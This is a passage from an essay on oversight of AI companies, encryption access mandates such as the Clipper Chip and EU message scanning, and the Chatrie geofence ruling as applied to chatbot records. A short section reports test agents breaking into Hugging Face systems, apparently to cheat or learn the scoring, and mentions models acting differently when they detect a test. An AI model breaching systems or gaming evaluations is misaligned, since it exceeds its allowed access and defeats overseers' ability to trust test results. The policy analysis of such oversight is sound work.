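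In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register while the hotel contested a demand to see it. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a legal duty to preserve its logs as soon as an inspector asks for them. This safeguard would matter more for AI companies than for hotels or factories, because software can delete a log in seconds.

An American law built on the chemical model could let inspectors make scheduled visits to developers above a certain size, with an administrative warrant if a company refused. They would check security, the isolation of test systems, and records of dangerous results, but not customers' conversations. Investigating a suspicion that a company had hidden a model or falsified its records would require a criminal warrant. Declarations would be the hardest part to copy, because no test shows that a model is dangerous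 as simply as a chemical test detects sarin in a sample. Results depend on the testers' skill, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### The July break-in

The strongest recent argument for outside inspection is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR's investigation gave a more precise account, in which the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

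No outsider had a right to examine the test beforehand or the logs afterwards. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, could investigate because OpenAI cooperated. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed the same month happened in April.

An inspector who examined the test systems in June might have noticed that they were not properly sealed. But this is far from certain, because engineers change such systems constantly and an annual visit would miss most of the changes. Inspection would be more reliably useful after an incident, when someone with no stake in the company's reputation needs to find out what happened.

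### Who can look inside an AI company now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there are signs of a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for the source code. It does not need a judge's permission. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

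But these powers cover documents and models, and do not include a right to enter a developer's offices. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a product's release, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have checked the July test in advance.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028 under a state law, SB 315. Like routine chemical inspections, these audits will not require any prior suspicion of the company. Until then, inspection of AI developers in the United States depends mostly on the companies' consent.

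Anthropic has gone furthest in admitting outside inspectors. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside experts work inside the company as "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

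Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

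OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

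Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An inspector with legal authority could protect employees who talk to evaluators in a way that a contractor cannot.

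The weakest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its commitments as internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside review and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes a further promise to work to ensure that the companies' systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord gives nobody a right to enter the companies' premises and sets no penalty for refusing entry. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord appears to have no legal force and that the new federal task force has no stated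 role in enforcing it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies, can compel them to hand over documents. It could also treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive if customers had relied on it. This gives the companies some reason to keep their pledges, though it may also encourage them to make vaguer ones.

### Liberty, secrecy and politics

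Inspecting developers intrudes much less on civil liberties than watching their users does. Monthly inspections of the six companies that signed the accord would total 72 visits a year, and the base-rate problem would not arise. Each company would also know about its inspections and could afford lawyers to contest them, whereas a bank customer never learns that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report.

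Inspectors could still intrude on customers' privacy if investigating an incident meant reading the logs of agents working for real customers. A law could require the company to remove customers' text before inspectors see the logs, and require inspectors to get a separate warrant if they needed to read that text. It should also bar them from passing on anything they happened to see about a customer, because otherwise the police would soon find inspections useful for other purposes.

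AI companies worry most openly about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might carry information to rivals. According to its sources, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable because a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, fit on a few portable drives and so could be smuggled out, unlike a chemical plant. The risk is lower when inspectors work on the company's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic.

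Deciding what inspectors may tell the public is harder, because the facts that reveal a danger are sometimes ones a competitor would like to know. Chemical inspectors face less of this conflict, since they can report that they found no listed chemical without describing how the plant works. For AI, the best compromise would probably be a fuller confidential report to the government and a shorter public one.

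Companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. This argument has some force against a duty to publish opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A law requiring AI developers to publish essays on the dangers of their own models might fail for similar reasons. Letting an inspector read existing test results is much easier to defend, because the inspector writes the report instead of the company.

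The most serious objection is that a president could misuse inspections politically, by sending inspectors to a company because he disliked its chatbot or by threatening a long investigation to win a concession on something else. The chemical weapons law limits this through neutral selection, yearly caps and a judge who sees why the government chose a site. Random selection would achieve little with six companies, but a statute could give each of them the same number of visits and require a judge's approval for any extra one. The inspectors would also need some independence from the White House. The present task force lacks this because it reports to the President and his chief of staff. Private evaluators are less open to this misuse because no president can send them to punish a company, but a company that dislikes their questions can let their contract expire.

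## The Clipper Chip, message scanning and access built into technology

A warrant or an inspection order helps only if officials can read what they find. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, so police who lawfully seize an encrypted file may learn nothing from it. Since 1993, several governments have tried to get companies to design their products so that the state can read encrypted information.

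### The Clipper Chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip for encrypting phone calls, which would sit in a device attached to an ordinary telephone. According to the White House (1993), the chip used stronger encryption than many commercial products and still let police listen to criminals' calls when the law allowed. The government would use the chip, and everyone else could choose whether to buy it.

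Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two parts. Denning's technical summary, *The Clipper Chip* (1993), explained that two separate agencies would hold the parts so that one corrupt official could not unlock anything alone. Attorney General Janet Reno chose the agencies in February 1994 and published rules for releasing the keys, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). She picked NIST, the federal standards agency, and a division of the Treasury, both part of the executive branch.

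At the start of every call, the two devices would agree on a key for that call only. Each chip would then send a copy of this "session key", locked with the chip's own secret key, along with its serial number. Police with a wiretap order would record the call, read the serial number using a key common to all Clipper chips, and ask both agencies for their parts of that chip's key. By combining the parts, they could unlock the session key and decrypt the conversation. The computer scientist Matt Blaze later pointed out in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the strength of the encryption made no difference to police.

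Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper Chip's design in 1994, while working at AT&T Bell Laboratories. A user could make a chip send a false copy of the session key that the other chip would accept as genuine. He told The New York Times (1994) that this would not help an outsider break into a call, but would let two people talk without the police being able to unscramble the conversation. NIST (1994) replied that the chip still met its basic goal of giving users security while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was a fair answer for most users, and Blaze's method was slow enough to be awkward on the phone, but the people the police wanted to hear had the most reason to use it.

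EFF, a digital-rights group, says the plan was dead by 1996 and credits public opposition as well as Blaze's discovery. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. The government also kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it freely. Anyone who disliked the chip could use free encryption software such as PGP, available since 1991. In a 1993 briefing paper that EPIC later obtained, officials had already concluded that built-in access would work only if every encryption product had it, and that this would require a law.

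### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way it could not undo, and the FBI asked Congress to help. Fifteen security experts, including Blaze, replied in a 2015 paper, *Keys Under Doormats*, that any access built in for the police is also a weakness attackers can exploit.

Well-designed messaging systems throw away each session key after use, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Letting the police read old messages requires someone to keep a key, which removes that protection. Built-in access also makes the software more complicated, and therefore more prone to mistakes. The NSA had some of the best codemakers in the world, yet an outsider found a flaw in its Clipper Chip. Whoever holds the keys becomes a target, since a single theft could expose millions of people. A company that gives access to American police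 will also find it hard to refuse the same to China or Russia.

The paper gave strong reasons to doubt that safe access is possible, but it did not prove it impossible. Companies already guard a few secrets whose theft would be disastrous, such as the keys that Apple uses to approve its software updates. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, Microsoft's former chief software architect, proposed that phone makers guard an unlocking key in the same way. Police would need a warrant and the phone itself, and unlocking the phone would permanently disable it, so nobody could do this secretly. Critics answered that a company rarely uses its update key, while staff would have to use an unlocking key thousands of times a year. Still, a scheme that requires physical possession of a phone is much less dangerous than one that opens messages in transit, because an attacker could not use it on a million people at once.

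The intrusions into American phone networks that became public in autumn 2024 are the best-known test of the argument. A 1994 law, CALEA, requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers working for China had broken into several phone companies. The hackers had stolen call records, reached the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. China could use such information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

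The wiretap systems were therefore an attractive target, as the 2015 paper predicted, but the hackers do not seem to have got in through them. American agencies later described break-ins through known flaws in routers, and the hackers could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system. An earlier Greek case supports the paper more directly. In 2004 and 2005 intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In December 2024 CISA responded to the American break-ins by advising senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted apps, which protect messages even when the network is compromised because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys.

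### What the police lost, and what they use instead

The police argue first that a judge who has found probable cause and approved a search has already considered the suspect's rights. If the search then fails because of how a company designed its product, they argue, a private business has in effect overruled the court.

Locked phones have hindered investigations of violent crimes. In 2015 someone shot Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her front door in Baton Rouge. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but the police could not unlock the phone, and a year later they had charged nobody. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed more than four months to open his iPhones, which would have given any accomplices time to disappear. It then found that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch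 until the night before the attack.

It is much harder to say how often this happens. The FBI told Congress that it had failed to open almost 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted that it had counted many of them more than once. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Nobody knows how many of those phones held evidence that would have solved a case.

Investigators have also found other ways to get evidence. Encryption usually leaves metadata exposed, meaning who contacted whom, when and from where. Specialist firms sell tools that unlock many seized phones. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, and dropped the case when an outside firm unlocked it.

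Police have also hacked whole services that criminals relied on. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users, and by 2023 the messages had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose 12,000 devices led to more than 800 arrests in 2021. People who leave mainstream products for more secretive ones may therefore be easier for the police to watch.

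These methods have drawbacks too. Hacking depends on flaws that the police do not report to the manufacturer, which leaves other users exposed. The EncroChat operation also collected all users' messages, on the assumption that nearly all of them were criminals. But breaking into each phone or network takes money and skilled work, so the police cannot easily do it to the whole population. That limit holds even if officials break the rules. It also means the police need to know where to look, so a lone offender whom nobody suspects will usually escape.

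### The EU's fight over scanning messages

Automatic scanning finds people whom nobody suspects. Many email and messaging companies look for child sexual abuse material by comparing each image's digital fingerprint, or "hash", with a database of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. They may also use AI to analyse text, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The AI tools can look for new abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

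In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order a service to scan for child sexual abuse images and grooming. Orders could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming, and could cover end-to-end encrypted services, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. A company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, so it would have to scan them on the user's phone before encryption, which security experts call client-side scanning. A group of these experts argued in a 2021 paper that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Apple planned a limited version for photos in 2021 and abandoned it in 2022, after many of the same experts objected.

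There is good evidence that scanning produces useful tips. When EU privacy law first covered messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning in Europe, and over the next 18 weeks the American centre that collects companies' reports received 58% fewer about the EU. But Germany's federal police judged that almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips they received in 2024 involved no crime under German law. That is a far smaller share than for banks' suspicious activity reports, but it still exposed many innocent people's private images to the police. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

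The error rate depends heavily on what the software is looking for. Matching a known image is a fairly mechanical comparison, while recognising grooming requires judging what two people mean. More than 600 scientists argued in an open letter in December 2026 that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent, as TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports. Even a 1% error rate would produce 10 million false flags a day on a service carrying a billion messages a day. The scientists also consider known-image matching easy to evade and less accurate than its makers claim. The chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, has called such criticisms misconceptions. The charity's head of policy thinks that searching only individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

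While the main law stalled, a temporary one let companies scan messages voluntarily. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. The head of Europol, the EU police agency, had expressed grave concern about investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Four large internet companies kept scanning without a clear legal basis.

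The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to a replacement on 23 July, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. It runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council's record shows that the Parliament amended the text on 9 July and did not reject it, although Mondaq describes the approval as bypassing two negative votes by the Parliament.

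In the talks on the permanent law, at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, and only of particular users with prior approval. The Council worries that companies would then find fewer images, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org. They probably would, since much of the value of scanning lies in finding offenders the courts don't yet know about.

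Both sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages alone. But a document leaked on 1 December showed the Irish presidency of the Council proposing to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Germany's bar association warned that this could open the way to client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The proposal would not force an unwilling company such as Signal to scan. National ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, the day the Internet Watch Foundation urged Ireland to reach a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December but were not close to agreeing on private messages.

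### Britain's secret order to Apple

In February 2025 the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted files in its iCloud storage service. The order was a technical capability notice. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that such a notice requires a company to be able to help when it receives a warrant. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The home secretary must consider it necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The government says it needs these notices to investigate serious crimes, including terrorism and child sexual abuse.

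Apple normally keeps keys to its customers' iCloud files, so it can open the files for the police. Customers who turn on an option called Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys themselves. Apple responded to the order by withdrawing that option in Britain. The order was meant to help the police reach suspects, but it left all British customers without Apple's strongest protection for stored files. A foreign government or a criminal who broke into Apple's systems could then read more of those files.

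The first order reportedly applied to users anywhere in the world, and the United States objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. By October the *Financial Times* was reporting a new order, limited to British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought another in July 2026, according to tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

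The government argued that national security prevented it from even confirming that a notice existed. TechRadar's *A victory for privacy* reports that the tribunal rejected this argument on 19 November 2026 but accepted that some details could stay secret. The hearing on the notice itself will probably take place in the first half of 2027. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, but Apple's iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted there.

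Secrecy had undermined the other safeguards. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Police often have to keep a warrant secret because the suspect might destroy evidence, but that reason is much weaker for an order that changes the security of millions of people who are not suspects.

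### Hosted chatbots and models run at home

Most AI companies can already read their customers' conversations, as Apple usually can with iCloud data, so governments don't need access built into the technology. That could change if other companies copy Apple, which already runs some AI requests on servers designed so that its own staff cannot read them. Police would then probably ask the companies to restore access.

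A mandate of that kind would affect everyone who uses the service, as the British order did. The danger described in *Keys Under Doormats* could also be worse with AI agents than with phones. An intruder who takes over a wiretap can listen, but one who takes over an official access point to an agent might also be able to give it instructions, and some agents can send emails or spend money. Access limited to copying logs would be safer, though it would still create a store of private records worth stealing.

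Scanning chats for attack plans would also resemble the less reliable half of the European proposal. There is no database of confirmed plans to match conversations against, so the software would have to infer the user's intent, as it does when detecting grooming.

People can avoid all this by running a model themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and use without a company monitoring them. The developer cannot recall the files once they have been downloaded. A skilled user can also undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

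Criminals can replace monitored encryption more easily than monitored AI. Free encryption software can be as strong as anything on sale, so a criminal who avoided the Clipper Chip gave up no security. The most capable AI models generally stay on their developers' servers, and large published models need expensive hardware. Someone who leaves a monitored service will usually have to accept a weaker model, and many criminals will not bother to switch. But published models keep improving, so monitoring a hosted service for a particular danger works only until a published model can provide the same dangerous help.

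Governments could try to prolong that period by restricting the publication of dangerous models or requiring monitoring features in AI chips. Once a model is public, though, the officials' 1993 conclusion applies: the control works only if it covers every product. Enforcing it would mean finding copies on private computers. Police would ordinarily need a warrant and probable cause for each one, and they would have very little evidence of probable cause against a person running a model at home.

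## Chatrie v. United States and the search of AI chat records

People who use a hosted chatbot leave records with the company that runs it, much as phone users do with Google. When police have a crime but no suspect, they can order such a company to search everyone's records for someone who fits. Michael Price, a defence lawyer in the leading case, told Laperruque and Hendrix (2026) in *What's at Stake in Chatrie v. United States* that lawyers call this a "reverse warrant" because police search before they have a suspect.

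Police use geofence warrants to find out which phones were in a given area at a given time, and keyword warrants to find out who searched for particular words online. A warrant requiring an AI company to identify who typed a particular prompt works the same way, and federal agents had obtained one by October 2025. The Supreme Court's decision of 29 June 2026 in Chatrie v. United States, which concerned a geofence warrant, is the best guide to how American judges will treat warrants for AI prompts.

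### One robbery and 19 phones

On 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more. On 14 June they asked a magistrate for a warrant to search Google's Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on, according to the US Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

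The magistrate approved a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and a process in three steps:

1. Google gave the police the locations, without names, of every phone in the circle from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. There were 19 users.
2. The police picked nine of them. Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle, still without names.
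3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google handed over their names, email addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area right after it. The evidence against him eventually included a gun that matched the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by a teller, and a confession. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and received a sentence of nearly 12 years, as Straight Arrow News' *Supreme Court throws out ‘geofence’ warrant case, sends back to lower court* reports.

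The search found the robber, but it also intruded on the privacy of innocent people. For three of the nine phones, the data showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital. The police first asked for the wider data and the account details of all 19 users, and the warrant did not prevent them from getting it. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Court noted that nobody is sure how often the warrants work.

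### From dialled numbers to phone locations

In 1976 a man robbed a woman in Baltimore and then began phoning her. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers he dialled from home. One of them was hers. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held, five to three, that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company. *Smith* and *Miller*, the bank-records case, both underlie the third-party doctrine.

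The Court first declined to apply the doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The records showed his location about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

The majority in *Carpenter* gave two reasons for treating phone location records differently from dialled numbers and cheques. Location records reveal far more, since people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and people do not really choose to share them, because it is hard to take part in modern life without a phone. But the Court ruled only on records covering seven days or more. It left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant, and whether they could request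 records for every phone in an area.

In Chatrie's case, a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, divided over that gap. The majority held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had exposed the data voluntarily and it covered only two hours. When the full court reheard the case, it split seven to seven on whether there had been a search and upheld the trial court's judgment in a single sentence.

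### What the Supreme Court held

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, who held that police carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain a person's phone-location records, even if the records cover only a short period and even if they come from a company.

Kagan reasoned that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter* because it typically logged 720 positions a day and people used it as a personal journal they could consult and edit. The government answered that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan replied that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and that police can choose the two hours they want from a complete record. She also doubted that anyone could apply a time limit sensibly. If police needed no warrant for six hours of records, an officer might request those from 6 a.m.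 to noon and then make another request starting at 12:30.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to do so and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. She also wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. If opting in ended their protection, the police could freely obtain their emails and photographs too.

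The Court returned the case to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether it met the requirements of probable cause and particularity (a close enough description of what officers may search and take) at each of the three steps. The Courthouse News headline *SCOTUS spurns geofence warrant used to solve 2019 robbery* goes too far, because the Court neither rejected this warrant nor banned the technique. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* describes the result more accurately, telling officers that attention will now shift to how well they justify and limit their warrants. The ruling also leaves room for warrantless searches in genuine emergencies.

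Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, went further, writing that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list, but it set no criteria for doing so and did not require them to return to the magistrate. They could therefore obtain more sensitive information about whomever they chose.

Even a ruling that the warrant was invalid may not help Chatrie. Under the good-faith exception, courts usually admit evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves defective. The trial court found that this warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence anyway. The Supreme Court left the good-faith question open, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes.

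In September, a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Quinlan, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*, 2026). By 20 October, the court had scheduled another argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026).

A federal judge in Mississippi has taken a much harder line on "tower dumps", a related technique in which phone companies hand over records of every device that connected to certain towers. The FBI wanted the records for nine locations in a gang investigation, and admitted that they would include "otherwise innocent and uninvolved individuals". On 5 August Judge Carlton Reeves ruled that tower dumps are always unconstitutional. The government appealed, then moved on 30 November to drop the appeal, according to RadarOnline's *Trump's DOJ Backs Down Over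 Cellphone Surveillance of Thousands of Americans* (2026). The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and if the court grants the government's motion, no higher court will review it.

### The dissent and Justice Gorsuch

Justice Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have heard the case. In July 2025 Google had moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices and said it could no longer answer this kind of warrant. The good-faith exception would also almost certainly keep Chatrie in prison regardless of the ruling. Alito therefore called the ruling an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure.

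On the main question, he argued that Google resembled the bank in *Miller*. Google used Chatrie's data to sell advertising and told users that it might share their information with the police, so it was not simply storing the data for him. He also thought *Carpenter* was different in three ways. The police there had obtained at least a week of records, the records covered everywhere the suspect went, and the suspect could have avoided creating them only by giving up his phone. By contrast, only about a third of Google's account holders had switched on Location History. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined these parts of the dissent.

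Alito also made a broader argument, which no other justice joined. For the first century of American history, he wrote, an order to produce documents was not a search. He added that Google had in any case given the police a spreadsheet of facts drawn from its files, and that a person does not own the fact that he was at a bank. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, the police could still have asked his proofreader whether he had been at the credit union.

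Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority that there had been a search, which made the outcome six to three, but he rejected its reasoning. He thinks the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which grew out of *Katz*, is too vague for judges to apply and has no basis in the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "papers, and effects", and in the 18th century "effects" meant personal property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Gorsuch therefore considered it Chatrie's property even though Google stored it, just as a car left with a valet still belongs to its owner.

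Gorsuch added that the search of Chatrie began when the government compelled Google to go through his data, before any officer had seen the results. On that view, an order to look through everybody's conversations might be a search of everybody. The majority did not address this.

### Letters, location history or bank records

Kagan's opinion does not mention chatbots. Judges will have to decide which older kind of record a conversation with one most resembles.

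A government lawyer would probably begin by comparing chat records to bank records. A customer who writes a cheque is dealing with the bank, and a chatbot user is in a sense dealing with the AI company, whose software reads every message and replies. Some companies also use conversations to train new models. This resembles Alito's description of Google, but Google's commercial use of the data did not persuade the majority. It asked whether people shared information in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see it. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash want the software to answer, and would be alarmed to learn that an employee had read the question.

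Letters are a better comparison. In 1878 the Supreme Court held that postal officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, and in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court extended similar protection to the contents of email. But a letter's recipient is free to give it to the police, so the comparison helps the government if the company is the recipient of a prompt, and helps the user if the chatbot is more like a notebook that responds.

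Location History is a useful comparison mainly because Kagan likened it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are on Google's servers. A saved chat history seems to belong on that list. It is usually more revealing than a map of someone's movements, because it can contain the reason for a doctor's visit as well as the visit itself. An AI agent's log may also contain actual emails and calendar entries.

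Even lawyers on the government's side accept much of this. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), Kerr supported the government in *Chatrie* but argued that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their "virtual private lockers" online. He thought Chatrie probably lacked enough control over his location records to claim that protection. He understood the government to concede at the hearing that the locker theory could cover photographs and calendar entries that users control (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument*, 2026). After the decision, he said that Americans may have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home (Stanford Law School, *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*).

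The police will therefore probably need a warrant for the text of a conversation. They may not need one for account records, since lower courts have let police obtain login addresses and similar details without a warrant, and *Chatrie* did not clearly change that. Such details can identify the person behind an account, so the user's privacy may depend heavily on how the police learn which account to ask about.

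### Chats as evidence

AI companies already receive government requests for users' data. OpenAI reported 71 such requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the blaze that became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, and cited a picture he had asked ChatGPT to make, which showed people fleeing a fire. In such cases investigators already have a suspect, so a warrant for his chats raises no new problem.

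The same month, *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify someone from his prompts. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a website for child sexual abuse material. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Agents did not need OpenAI's answer, because the man had told the undercover agent enough about his life for them to identify him.

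This was a reverse warrant, but it was easy to justify because the agents knew the suspect had typed those words and hardly anyone else was likely to have.

Courts have also begun to decide whether chats are privileged. Privilege, which is separate from the Fourth Amendment, keeps certain communications, such as those between lawyer and client, out of evidence even when the police obtained them lawfully. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of New York rejected a claim of privilege by Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of fraud, who had used Anthropic's Claude to work through his defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities.

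That month a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare. The judge protected the material as work product, meaning preparation for litigation, and reasoned that an AI program is a tool, so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own lawyer. Neither ruling creates a general privilege for conversations with a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for one, comparing it to the confidentiality of talking to a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would protect people who confide in a chatbot, but it would keep much more evidence from prosecutors than a warrant requirement would, because they could not use a poisoner's conversations even after a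 judge had found probable cause.

### Every user who asked about ricin

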